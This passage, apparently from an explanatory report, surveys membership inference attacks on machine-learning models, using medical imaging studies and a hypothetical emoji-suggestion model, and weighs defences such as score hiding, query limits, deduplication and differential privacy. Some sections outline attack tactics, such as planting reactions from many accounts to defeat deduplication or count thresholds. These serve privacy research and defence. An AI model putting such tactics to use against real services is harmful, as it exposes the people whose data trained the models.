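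When the researchers pooled all records in the usual way, the attack did little better than guessing on any of the datasets. But every dataset included a small group of highly exposed patients, some with scores close to 1. The researchers had guarded against overfitting, and the models' diagnostic performance was within a few percentage points of published results.

Patients with more records tend to have higher maximum scores, partly by chance. But with 200 models, the standard error for a record that leaks nothing is only about 0.04, so chance cannot explain scores near 1.

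A more serious problem is that all 200 models drew their training data from the same pool of patients. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) show that this makes the models more alike than models trained on fresh data would be, which inflates the AUC. When each model trains on half of the pool, their simplest correction divides the number inside Φ by √2. A score of 0.95 then becomes 0.88, and 0.99 becomes 0.95. The correction was too strong in some of their tests, and they did not apply it to Knolle and colleagues' data. Applying it there would probably reduce the number of patients with near-perfect scores without removing the large differences between patients.

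Jälkö and colleagues also support reporting individuals' risk. They cite a 2024 study in which an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% detected one record 99.9% of the time, although the average detection rate across all records was 4%.

### A cheap attack on two public models

Training 200 models is a way to measure risk, but an attacker may not need to do it. Knolle and colleagues also attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models with RMIA, using a third public model as the only reference model. They trained no models, queried the target model once per X-ray, and did not need a graphics processor. The attack's AUC was 0.61 against one model and 0.65 against the other.

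In this test, the members came from one hospital and the non-members from another, so the attack may have partly been telling the hospitals apart. Knolle and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the figures hard to compare with those from standard tests, but argue that a real attacker would face such differences too. They are right, but an attacker who already knows where an X-ray was taken learns nothing if the model's outputs reveal only the hospital.

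An attacker may not need the complete record. Knolle and colleagues blanked out most of each emergency department record, leaving details such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. In another test, they kept only one of the twelve signals in each electrocardiogram. The attack became weaker overall, but some patients still had high scores. This suggests that someone attacking an emoji model might not need the exact wording of a distinctive message if they remember most of it, although nobody has tested this on chat messages.

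### Larger models and smaller groups

Knolle and colleagues found that the number of highly exposed patients grew quickly with model size. The table shows results for skin photographs, each counted as a separate patient because the dataset does not identify patients. A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a series of patches.

| Model | Image size in pixels | Share of patients with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
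|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 64 × 64 | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 64 × 64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer | 64 × 64 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Same vision transformer | 128 × 128 | 1 in 10 |

The biggest jump, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, came from giving the same transformer more detailed images, so model size cannot explain the whole increase. On one of the chest X-ray collections, exposure also rose with model size, though it was lower overall. The transformers were worse at diagnosis there than the convolutional networks, so a larger model can increase the risk without being more useful.

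Exposure was also uneven between groups. Knolle and colleagues compared the highest-scoring 1% of records with the whole dataset. In the emergency department data, this 1% contained 31% more records from Black patients than expected, 18% more from patients with cancer, and 126% more from patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. Among the highest-scoring mammograms, images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common as expected, although the model's task was to classify breast density and it was not given those findings.

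Groups with a large excess usually made up less than 20% of a dataset. Group size correlated only weakly to moderately with exposure, so it is at most part of the explanation. If emoji models behave the same way, their most exposed messages would come disproportionately from small groups, such as people who write in a language few other customers use.

### The argument that the threat is weak

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) argue in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* that these attacks pose little danger under realistic conditions. They consider an attack a genuine threat only if it meets all five of their criteria. They applied these criteria to 13 well-known attacks, which their creators had tested in 61 combinations of attack and dataset.

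| Condition | Requirement | Result of the review |
|---|---|---|
| C0: sensitive disclosure | The training data covers a whole population, people who look the same to the attacker share the same secret, and the attacker's prior knowledge is plausible | No dataset covered its whole population |
| C1: no overfitting | Accuracy on training data is at most 10 percentage points higher than on new data | Met in 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
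| C2: competitive model | Accuracy is within 5% of the best known model's | Met in 12 of the 50 combinations with enough information |
| C3: reliable inference | The false positive rate is near zero, and at least 95% of positive results are correct when 10% of candidates are members | Met in 16 of 61 combinations |
| C4: affordable attack | The attack costs less than training the target model | 8 of the 13 attacks were expensive, mostly because they needed two or more extra models |

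No attack met C1 to C4 together. Jebreel and colleagues attribute this partly to the common practice of setting aside half of the data for reference models, which leaves the target model with less training data and makes it overfit.

C0, the most unusual condition, leads to what Jebreel and colleagues call a paradox. If the training data covers only part of a population, the target can plausibly deny being in it, because someone else may match everything the attacker knows about the target. If the data covers everyone, the attacker already knows that the target is in it. They argue that in both cases membership inference cannot reveal a secret about the target with certainty.

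### How likely a positive result is to be right

C3 depends on the prior, the probability that a candidate was in the training data before the attacker queries the model. Most experiments make half of the candidates members, but in practice members are usually a small minority, which lowers the attack's precision (the share of positive results that are correct). Jebreel and colleagues calculate it as

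precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

where p is the prior, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate.

Suppose an attack identifies 1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and the attacker tests 100,000 sentences. If 10% of them were in the training data, the attack flags 100 of the 10,000 members and 90 of the 90,000 non-members, for a precision of 53%. If only 1% were in the training data, it flags 10 members and 99 non-members, and the precision falls to 9%.

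The same reasoning applies to a single likelihood ratio. The attacker multiplies the prior odds by the ratio:

odds after the query = odds before the query × Λ

In the earlier worked example, the Juniper message had a likelihood ratio of about 20. With a prior of 1%, this raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of about 17%. To be 95% sure, the attacker would need a ratio of about 1,900.

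| Prior | Precision with 1% true and 0.1% false positives | Precision with 19% true and 5% false positives | Probability after a likelihood ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 79% | 95% |
| 10% | 53% | 30% | 69% |
| 1% | 9% | 4% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.4% | 2% |

The middle column uses the success rate of Hughes and colleagues' attack on the distress classifier. An attacker who used this attack on a pool of conversations of which 1% were members would be wrong about 96% of the people it flagged.

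Jebreel and Sánchez also measured precision directly in their LiRA tests on CIFAR-10 models trained to avoid overfitting. Precision averaged 91% at a prior of 10%. At a prior of 1%, it averaged 67% and varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. When the models had first been trained on other images, average precision at the 10% prior was only 71%. An attacker has just one target model and cannot tell whether the attack works well on it.

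### Where the two papers disagree

Knolle and colleagues published their paper about three months after Jebreel and colleagues, and neither group discusses the other's paper. Both groups accept that attacks on well-trained models usually do poorly on average. They disagree about whose risk should count, how certain an attacker has to be, and what resources an attack requires.

C1 relies on a model's average accuracy, which can hide a few exposed records. For a patient with an AUC of 0.95, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% detects the record 22% of the time, if the log-odds have the same spread with and without that record. The attack's precision is 96% at a prior of 10%, enough to satisfy C3, and 69% at a prior of 1%. With Jälkö and colleagues' correction, the detection rate falls to 7%, and the precision falls to 89% and 43% at the same two priors. Some patients in Knolle and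 colleagues' study could therefore meet the standard for reliability, but a patient at the 0.95 cut-off might not.

Jebreel and colleagues also object that retraining a model from a different random starting point often changes which records an attack flags. Jebreel and Sánchez found the same problem with LiRA, although LiRA's ranking of records by likelihood ratio was more stable. The objection is weaker against the scores near 1 in Knolle and colleagues' study, because each of those scores summarises 200 separately trained models.

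The disagreement over certainty is harder to settle with data. Jebreel and colleagues write that an attack should significantly shift what the attacker believes, but C3 requires a precision of at least 95%. A query that raises the probability that a message was in the training data from 1% to 17% shifts the attacker's belief a lot, but the message was still probably absent. Jebreel and colleagues concede that such a result could give an attacker a lead to investigate. A court should not accept it as proof that someone was a patient, but an insurer or a journalist might act on much weaker evidence, in which case plausible deniability does not help the patient much.

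The paradox is also less convincing for detailed records than for tables of basic facts. Many people have the same age, sex and postcode, but a chest X-ray is almost always unique to one person. If everyone in a training set has cancer, showing that a particular X-ray was in it reveals that the patient has cancer, even if the set covers only a small fraction of cancer patients. Jebreel and colleagues recognise that membership in such a dataset can itself be sensitive, which is hard to reconcile with their requirement that the data cover a whole population.

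Knolle and colleagues' attack on the public X-ray models shows that an attacker can sometimes avoid training any models. But that attack is far from reliable, with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65, and the researchers do not report its precision. Their near-perfect scores come from comparing many models trained with and without each patient. To exploit those differences, an attacker would usually have to train reference models. Neither paper describes an attack that both requires little computation and works reliably against a well-trained model.

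Jebreel and colleagues make a good case against treating every positive result as a privacy breach. But their evidence does not show that people in the training data are safe, because most of it consists of averages, which cannot rule out that a few individuals are exposed.

### What membership reveals in an emoji model

The harm also depends on what the people in the training data have in common. In *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle told Physics World that the risk grows as this group becomes more specific. Discovering that someone is a UK citizen does little damage, but discovering that they had a particular cancer treatment could affect their insurance.

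For most emoji models, revealing that someone's messages were in the training data would do little harm. Showing that Dana's messages helped train Google's keyboard model would reveal little more than that she uses a very common keyboard. For the message classifier, it would reveal that her employer uses the chat service and has not opted out. Membership would be more sensitive if a company trained a model only on messages from, say, a support group for employees with an illness.

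Learning that a particular message was in the training data can reveal more than learning that a person's data was, provided the attacker does not already know that someone wrote the message. If a rival guesses the sentence "Juniper signs on Friday", a positive result suggests that someone wrote it and that the merger it refers to is about to go ahead. A rival who already had a leaked screenshot of the message would learn only that it was used for training.

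The value of such a guess depends on the prior. Suppose the rival tries thousands of sentences about possible mergers, and only one in a thousand was ever written. A likelihood ratio of 20 then raises a sentence's probability from 0.1% to 2%. Now suppose the rival knows that the signing is due this week, and is sure that someone has written exactly one of the five sentences that name a weekday. Each has a prior of 20%. If the Friday sentence has a likelihood ratio of 20 and the other four have a ratio of 1, its probability rises to 20 / (20 + 4), or 83%. A rival deciding whether to make a competing offer could find that useful, although it falls short of the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require.

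The wording matters for the same reason. Finding a sentence with a code name in the training data, unlike finding "Thanks!", points to the company that uses that name, even though the data covers only a small part of all workplace chat.

For emoji models, the easier inference is therefore usually less damaging. An attacker can detect a person more easily by combining many of their messages, but often learns only which service that person uses. Detecting a guessed sentence in the training data can expose a secret, but this requires a good guess and relies on a single message. The sentiment results suggest that most such attempts would fail.

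### When European law treats a model as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information. Under Recital 26, whether information is anonymous depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, given the cost, time and available technology. Jebreel and colleagues cite this recital in support of C4. They think regulators may be overestimating the risk from classifiers and could consider relaxing the rules.

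The European Data Protection Board, made up of the EU's national data protection authorities, applied this test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. It concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and asked authorities to decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone using reasonably likely means could extract personal data about the people in its training data, or obtain such data through queries. Authorities can consider resistance to membership and attribute inference as part of the evidence.

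The Board's standard applies to every person whose data trained the model, so a low average success rate would not be enough by itself. Here the standard is closer to Knolle and colleagues' approach. But it also considers the attacker's effort, as Jebreel and colleagues do, and it does not require the likelihood to be zero.

An emoji model could meet this standard and still reveal a business secret, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. If the rival learns that Juniper signs on Friday but cannot connect the sentence to a person, the model may still count as anonymous.

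## Hiding scores, limiting queries and reducing overfitting

A company can make these attacks harder by hiding or distorting the model's scores, restricting who queries the model and how often, or changing the training so that the model memorises less. None of these measures carries a mathematical guarantee. Most require few resources, and some also improve the suggestions. But they have often done badly in independent tests, mainly because the researchers who proposed them had tested them only against attackers who did not adapt to the defence.

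### Hiding or distorting the scores

The simplest defence is to show an emoji without any scores, as chat services already do. Label-only attacks get around this by changing the input and checking whether the emoji changes.

Rounding the scores gives less protection. If a service rounds to one decimal place, an attacker can't tell 0.31 from 0.34. But training on the Juniper message might raise the duck's score from 0.05 to 0.60, and no sensible rounding would hide that. Choquette-Choo and colleagues expect rounding to fail against label-only attacks, as would any defence that changes the scores but not the top answer.

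The best-known defence of this type is MemGuard, which Jia, Salem and colleagues introduced in *MemGuard* (2019). It works in three steps:

1. The company trains its own attack model, which estimates from a set of confidence scores whether the input was in the training data.
2. For each query, the company looks for a small change to the scores that brings this estimate to 50% without changing which answer comes first.
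3. The company applies the change with a certain probability, chosen to keep the average distortion within a set budget.

Jia and colleagues kept the top answer fixed because they thought that losing even 1% of accuracy could be unacceptable in fields such as medicine. In their tests, attacks on the defended model did no better than guessing. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, repeated the tests with an attacker who knows about the defence and sets thresholds using a reference model with the same defence. The table shows the accuracy of the best attack in each case. Guessing is right 50% of the time.

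| Data | No defence | MemGuard, as first reported | MemGuard, retested | One-query guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 81.1% | 50.1% | 69.1% | 68.7% |
| Hospital stays | 79.4% | 50.3% | 74.2% | 74.2% |

MemGuard never changes the top answer, which is all the one-query guess uses, so it can't reduce an attacker's accuracy below the figures in the last column. An attacker can do better with repeated queries. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues added MemGuard to their own models, the score-based attack's accuracy fell to 50%, while the label-only attack worked as well as before.

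Researchers still propose defences that distort the scores. HAMP trains a model to be less confident, then replaces its scores with random ones in the same order. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) criticises HAMP for treating every query alike, regardless of risk. The bigger problem for emoji suggestions is that HAMP keeps the order the same, so the user would see the same menu of three emoji. Someone who has extracted the model from a phone keyboard can also skip the step that distorts the scores.

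### Limiting and monitoring queries

A limit on queries slows an attack but doesn't stop an attacker who needs only a few queries, such as the rival who compared three code names or the colleague who tried twelve cities. Choquette-Choo and colleagues add that an attacker with several accounts can make more queries, because each account has its own limit.

The company could also watch for suspicious queries, such as a dozen sentences that differ only in the name of a city. Attackers can spread such queries over several accounts, so some detectors compare the queries of all users. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues show in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that this comparison creates a new leak. They studied a detector that stores a fingerprint of every query and rejects any later query that closely resembles it. An attacker who submits a picture and gets a rejection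 learns that somebody has submitted it before. In a test with 1,000 pictures that users had submitted and 1,000 that they had not, the attack distinguished the two groups perfectly.

In a chat service, every message for which the model suggests an emoji is a query. A detector that compares queries across accounts would therefore let a rival check whether someone had written "Juniper signs on Friday", even if that person's employer had opted out of training. Comparing queries only within each account avoids this leak, but an attacker can then evade the detector by using several accounts.

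Access control is more effective, because someone who can't query a model can't attack it through its outputs. But it keeps outsiders away from only one of the three emoji systems, the count table, and it can't exclude the colleague, who needs access to do their job.

### Training a model that memorises less

A company can also try to reduce overfitting. The simplest way is early stopping, which reduced the leaks in the Smart Reply experiment. When Song and Mittal tested it on models trained on purchases and hospital stays, it reduced the accuracy of the best attack from about 68% to about 59%, but also lowered the models' accuracy on new records by four or five percentage points.

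Song and Mittal compared early stopping, which shortens training, with adversarial regularisation, which trains the model alongside an attack model and penalises it whenever the attack succeeds. In the original evaluation of adversarial regularisation, attacks were 51% to 52% accurate. Using better attacks, Song and Mittal measured 59% to 60%, about the same as for early stopping when it reduced the model's accuracy by a similar amount.

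Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried other standard techniques on a model trained on 2,500 small images. With most of them, even the one-query guess remained at least 60% accurate. Apart from differential privacy, only a strong penalty on large weights consistently reduced leakage, and it made the model noticeably worse at its task. Retraining only the last layer of a model trained on other data was more promising, since no attack then did better than the one-query guess. A company could build a message classifier this way from a language model never trained on private messages.

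Reducing overfitting can also make some attacks stronger. Training on shifted copies of each image raised the same model's accuracy on new images from 49.7% to 58.7% and weakened the usual attacks. But an attacker who submitted shifted copies did better than before, because the model had learned to recognise them. If a company trained an emoji classifier on reworded versions of each message, an attacker might similarly benefit from submitting those rewordings.

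These techniques give the least protection to the most vulnerable records. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (2025) examined the images that an attack could still identify as training data with few false alarms. Most were atypical of their class, such as a tiny bird in a large sky or a cat half hidden by a red net.

### Cleaning the training data

A company can also remove duplicates before training, which reduces memorisation because models memorise repeated text more readily. In the Juniper example, the classifier would see the sentence and its duck emoji once instead of twelve times. The company would lose some information about which reactions are popular, since twelve uses of the duck with that sentence would count as one.

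Scrubbing replaces names and other identifying details with placeholders. If "Juniper", "Willow" and "Aspen" all became the same placeholder, the classifier couldn't treat the three sentences differently, and the rival's comparison would fail. But it is difficult to recognise what to replace. Juniper is an ordinary word, a list of names won't include a code name invented last week, and "medical leave" contains no name. Scrubbing also leaves the rest of the message available for membership inference, as it did with the hospital notes. In the post *Five things privacy experts know about AI*, the privacy consultant Ted counts deduplication and the removal of identifiers among the ad hoc measures that make attacks only slightly harder, though this is an expert's opinion and the post reports no experiment.

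A minimum-count threshold removes words and phrases used by fewer than a set number of people. This would remove most code names and private jokes without anyone having to recognise them, but the result depends on whom the company counts. The Juniper sentence has one author and a dozen people who reacted to it. With a threshold of ten, it stays in the training data if the company counts the people who reacted, but not if it counts authors. A code name used by a thousand employees of one organisation would stay in either way, and the company would have to count organisations to remove it.

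Phrases close to the threshold can still reveal who used them. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, studied this in tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces for a language model. A common type of tokenizer learns from a body of text, and a string gets its own entry in the vocabulary only if it is frequent enough. In simplified form:

string is in the vocabulary ⇔ uses by everyone else + uses in the candidate dataset ≥ threshold

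If the threshold is 50 and "Juniper" occurs 45 times elsewhere and 12 times in one company's messages, the word enters the vocabulary only because of that company. Jain and colleagues therefore look at how much of a dataset consists of entries that are rare in reference tokenizers. They found that minimum-count filtering weakened the attack, but an attacker who adapted to the filter still did better than guessing at realistic vocabulary sizes. Their test is easier than an attack on an emoji model because it concerns a whole dataset and the attacker can read the vocabulary directly.

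### When the filter itself leaks

Filters can leak because their treatment of one record depends on other records. Debenedetti and colleagues demonstrated this with deduplication. A rival could try the emoji version of their attack as follows:

1. The rival posts "Juniper signs on Friday" in its own workspace and reacts with a cactus.
2. Before training, the company deletes every copy of any sentence that occurs more than once, whatever the reactions.
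3. If nobody else has written the sentence, the rival's copy survives and the new classifier may suggest a cactus. If somebody has, the company deletes both copies and the classifier never sees the cactus.

If the model doesn't suggest the cactus, that is therefore evidence that someone else wrote the sentence. In tests on CIFAR-10 images, this attack found 98% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Without deduplication, the best attack with planted copies found 6.3%. If the filter keeps one copy at random, it keeps the planted copy half the time, and the detection rate falls to 41%. A filter that also reduces each group of near-copies to one picture doesn't help. When the attacker planted eight altered pictures that each resembled the target but not one another, the attack still found 90% of members.

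The attack works only if a cactus reaction left in the training data noticeably changes the classifier's output. One odd reaction can do this in data from 25,000 images, but it might leave no trace among hundreds of millions of messages, in which case an attacker would learn nothing from failing to find one.

A minimum-count threshold has a similar weakness. If the company keeps phrases that at least 20 people have used, a rival with 19 accounts can post the Juniper sentence from each, always with a cactus. The phrase then passes the threshold only if someone else has used it.

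Debenedetti and colleagues also found that deduplication can invalidate a calculated privacy guarantee. They planted 256 near-copies of one image, removed duplicates and then trained with differential privacy. Removing the original image changed which near-copies survived, so one record affected far more of the training data than the calculation assumed. When the calculated ε was 1, 1.5 or 3, the true value was at least 7.5, 17 or 22 respectively. They still recommend deduplication, because they consider repeated data a much greater risk than this attack.

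Filters in federated learning can also reveal who is taking part. Some systems reduce the influence of devices that send nearly identical updates, to guard against one person controlling many devices. An attacker can join with data similar to a target's and watch whether the model learns from it. If it doesn't, the target is probably taking part. In an experiment with only five ordinary participants, this attack was right 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for an attack that didn't use the filter. A keyboard model trained on a large number of phones would be much harder to test this way.

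Even a model that never trains on private data can leak it if that data influenced the choice of training examples. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (*Curation Leaks*, 2026) used small private image collections to select similar pictures from a public pool of 12.8 million, and assumed that a company would train only on the selected pictures. By planting pictures that the selection would pick only if a particular private image was present, they identified up to 21.4% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. After confirming that planted pictures leave a detectable mark, they checked only whether the selection had picked them, instead of training a new model for every test.

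The leak depended on how the selection used the private data. Matching each public picture to its nearest private image exposed some images at every collection size. Averaging over the whole collection protected large collections but not small ones. Removing the most exposed private images did not solve the problem, because others then became exposed.

### Tests on the most exposed records

Most of these defences look better on average than for the worst-affected people. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) give the contrived example of a defence that publishes whether one particular person is in the training data and reveals nothing about anyone else. This defence looks almost perfectly private when averaged over 50,000 records.

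They therefore measured leakage on canaries, which are records designed to be as exposed as the most vulnerable real ones. They chose 500 images as canaries, usually giving them random wrong labels, and trained 64 models for each defence. Each canary was in the training sets of half the models, and the other 49,500 images were in every training set. They also adapted the attack and the canaries to each defence.

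| Defence | How it works | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| HAMP | Lowers confidence and randomises the scores | Mislabelled images, with a label-only attack |
| RelaxLoss | Stops the loss on training data from falling below a set level | Mislabelled images |
| SELENA | Trains several models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model on answers from those that had not seen each record | Mislabelled images with a near-copy in the training data |
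| Data-free distillation | Trains a final model on artificial images labelled by a model that saw the real ones | Mislabelled images |
| Self-supervised learning | Learns from images without their labels, then adds a simple classifier | Images unlike the rest of the data |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacks found from 2 to more than 50 times as many canaries as ordinary images. Data-free distillation had seemed the most private of the five on average, yet the attack found 72% of its canaries. SELENA's first stage provably reveals nothing about a record when queried on that record alone. The proof doesn't cover similar records, and the attack found 53% of mislabelled images that could have a near-copy in the data. That weakness could matter in workplace chat, where people often write almost the same sentence.

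Aerni and colleagues then trained models with the standard method for differential privacy, but added so little noise that the formal guarantee was meaningless. With ε above 3,000, the model was slightly more accurate than HAMP, the most private of the five defences, and leaked a tenth as much. Two of the defences were a little more accurate than any of these models, but leaked much more.

All of this evidence comes from one set of images, and the canaries are worst cases by design. But an unexpected emoji is close to a wrong label, so the results are a reason to doubt any defence for emoji suggestions tested only on average messages.

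Two papers from 2026 build on this method. In *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, Rita, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) use the same arrangement of 500 canaries and 64 models on three image datasets, and show that an attacker can do without reference models. The attacker compares the target model's score on a record with its scores on similar records that were not in the training data. In many of their tests, this worked nearly as well as attacks with reference models, so a company can't rely on the cost of training reference models to deter attackers. The rival who compared Juniper with Willow and Aspen used a crude version of the same idea. The comparison records must not be too similar to the original, because memorising a record also affects the model's scores on close copies of it.

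Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, show that filtering training data need not undermine a privacy guarantee. During training, they leave out records that look like outliers, judging each one only by how the privately trained model responds to it, not by direct comparison with other records. Removing one person's record therefore can't change the filter's decisions in the way it can with deduplication, and they prove that the original guarantee still holds. Accuracy hardly fell, and existing attacks found almost no leakage, though Modi and colleagues caution that stronger attacks may find more. For an emoji model, such a filter would probably discard the Juniper duck, along with some harmless reactions from small groups with unusual habits.

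### Slack's published design

Slack's count-table design instead keeps message text out of the part that learns. The following assessment is based on Slack's published descriptions, not a test of the product. Slack says only that the product "might" work this way.

| Design choice | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An outside model labels the sentiment | The model that reads messages has not trained on them, so it can't have memorised them | The label still depends on the text |
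| Slack's own model uses only emoji frequencies | Names, cities and code words never reach the learned part | Every reaction changes a count |
| Suggestions draw on one workspace | Nothing crosses between organisations | Colleagues can query the counts |
| Organisations can opt out | Their data no longer trains shared models | Slack still uses the data within their own workspace |

The first two choices prevent the attacks on the Juniper message and on Dana's move. "Juniper signs on Friday" and "Willow signs on Friday" should get the same sentiment label, and so the same suggestions, whether or not anyone has written either sentence. The twelve cities would also look alike. If there are three labels (positive, neutral and negative), a reaction can add at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information about the text to the counts. Having a short list of possible secrets or using distinctive wording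 therefore doesn't help an attacker.

Using only one workspace's counts keeps out rivals and other customers, but fewer people then contribute to each count. A dozen duck reactions could make the duck the first suggestion for every cheerful message in a ten-person workspace, though they would change nothing visible in a company with thousands of positive reactions. A colleague in the small workspace would learn that somebody has been using the duck, but not what the joke was about. The colleague can still use test messages to work out the gaps between counts.

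Slack's example doesn't make clear whether Slack counts reactions separately for each channel or across the whole workspace. Slack describes a party popper emoji that is common "in a particular channel", but then refers to frequencies "in that workspace". Separate counts for each channel would be smaller and easier to infer from the suggestions. But if only the channel's members saw those suggestions, they would learn little that they couldn't already see by scrolling up. A single count for the whole workspace would be riskier if it included private channels.

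The opt-out doesn't affect this risk. Slack says that after an organisation opts out, its data is used to improve the experience in its own workspace, and the count table does only that. An opt-out would matter much more for a message classifier, or if Slack also used a model trained across customers to rank the emoji. Slack also promises that when it uses customer data to improve its services, it won't identify a customer or individual to any third party as the source of the data, but it is unclear whether a colleague in the same workspace counts as a third party.

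Slack could reduce the remaining risk by leaving private channels out of the counts, updating the counts less often, or waiting until several people have used an emoji before suggesting it. Each step would make a single reaction harder to detect, but a colleague who already knows everyone else's reactions could still subtract them and find the one that is left.

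## Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy protects an emoji reaction even from a colleague who knows all the other reactions. The company adds enough randomness to whatever it releases that the release would probably have looked much the same without that reaction. This works for neural networks as well as tables, and the protection can be proved mathematically.

### The definition, and what it means for an attacker

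Let M stand for the whole procedure that turns private data into a release, including its random choices. The release could be a count table or a trained model. Take any two datasets D and D′ that are identical except for one record, which only one of them contains. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible releases,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

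Either dataset can be the one with the extra record, so the limit applies in both directions. A smaller ε forces the two probabilities closer together, while δ allows a small chance that the limit fails. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, prefer a δ below 1 divided by the number of records. With a δ of about 1 divided by that number, a company could publish one record picked at random and still satisfy the definition.

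*DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) describes differential privacy as approximating the effect of an individual opting out. When ε is small, the model behaves almost as if any one contributor had opted out, but not as if all of them had.

The limit on attackers follows directly. However elaborate an attacker's test is, it comes down to a set of releases for which the attacker answers "member". Call this set S. If the Juniper message was in the training data, the probability that the release falls in S is the true positive rate. If the message was not there, the same probability is the false positive rate. The definition therefore becomes

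true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Applying the definition to the "non-member" answers gives a second limit:

true positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − false positive rate)

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that limits of this kind on an attacker's two error rates are equivalent to the original definition of differential privacy. The values in the table follow from these limits when δ is negligible. The last column shows how far a single release could raise an attacker's belief that a message was in the training data, starting from 1%.

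| ε | e^ε | Highest true positive rate at 0.1% false positives | Highest probability of membership, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 4 | 55 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

At ε = 8 the first limit would allow a true positive rate of 298%, so only the second limit applies, and it allows almost any rate. The last column follows because no likelihood ratio can exceed e^ε when δ is 0. The ratio of 20 in the Juniper example would therefore be impossible at ε = 1 and requires an ε of at least 3.

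These limits hold whatever the attacker knows. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who has the model's parameters and controls all the training data except the record in question. The limits therefore apply to the rival who plants cactus reactions and to anyone with unlimited reference models.

The limits describe the worst case, and real attacks usually achieve much less. In the canary tests described earlier, even a model with ε above 3,000 leaked little. According to *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025), deep learning researchers commonly aim for an ε below 10, although in theory an ε of about 10 permits attribute inference with more than 99% accuracy. A company that chooses such a value relies partly on the weakness of known attacks.

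### Adding noise to the count table

The count table is the simplest system to protect. Suppose the company wants to hide any single reaction to a positive message. One reaction changes one count by one. The company adds random noise to every count before the system ranks the emoji, and draws it from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If the true count is c, the probability density of a published value y is proportional to

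e^(−|y − c| / b)

where b is the scale of the noise. Moving c by one changes this density by a factor of at most e^(1/b). With b = 1/ε the factor is at most e^ε, as the definition requires. More generally,

b = Δ / ε

Here Δ is the sensitivity, the largest total change that one unit of data can make to the counts. *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) gives the general form of this rule.

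In the workspace with 180 party poppers, 150 thumbs-up and 70 rockets, the noise at ε = 1 has a scale of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1.4. The company might publish counts of 181.3, 148.9 and 70.6, and the suggestions would stay the same.

The noise does hinder the colleague who watched for a reaction on Sunday night, when the thumbs-up stood at 181 and the party popper at 180. With noise, the party popper comes first 50% of the time if somebody has added the reaction and 28% of the time if nobody has, so seeing it first is now only weak evidence of a reaction. The company must not update the ranking after every reaction, though, because each visible update is a new release that adds to the privacy loss.

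Hiding everything one person has done takes more noise. If the company counts at most 20 reactions per person, one person can change the counts by at most 20 in total. The sensitivity is therefore 20, and so is the noise scale at ε = 1.

Publishing the table repeatedly also requires more noise. Suppose the company publishes the running totals every day for a month, with fresh noise at ε = 1 each time. If a count doesn't change, an attacker can average its 30 published values, which cuts the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 to about 0.26 and practically reveals the count. *DP-SelFT* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the composition rule, which accounts for this by adding up the ε values of all releases made from the same data. The month's total is therefore 30. To keep the total at 1, the company can use only ε = 1/30 per day, which multiplies the noise scale by 30.

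| What ε = 1 covers | Noise scale | Standard deviation | Chance that the thumbs-up wrongly ranks above the party popper |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reaction, one publication | 1 | 1.4 | Almost 0 |
| One person's 20 reactions, one publication | 20 | 28 | 20% |
| One reaction, 30 daily publications | 30 | 42 | 28% |
| One person's 20 reactions, 30 daily publications | 600 | 849 | 49% |

In the last row, the ranking of the two emoji is nearly random. But the noise doesn't depend on the size of the workspace. With a hundred times as many reactions, the gap between the two emoji is 3,000 instead of 30, and the same noise reverses their order only about 1% of the time. Differential privacy therefore has little effect on the suggestions at a large company, but is nearly unusable for a team of ten, where individual reactions are also the easiest to detect.

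Publishing weekly instead of daily would help. Counting only the reactions since the last publication would also help, because each reaction would appear in just one table. A person who reacts every day would still appear in all of them.

### Choosing the unit of privacy

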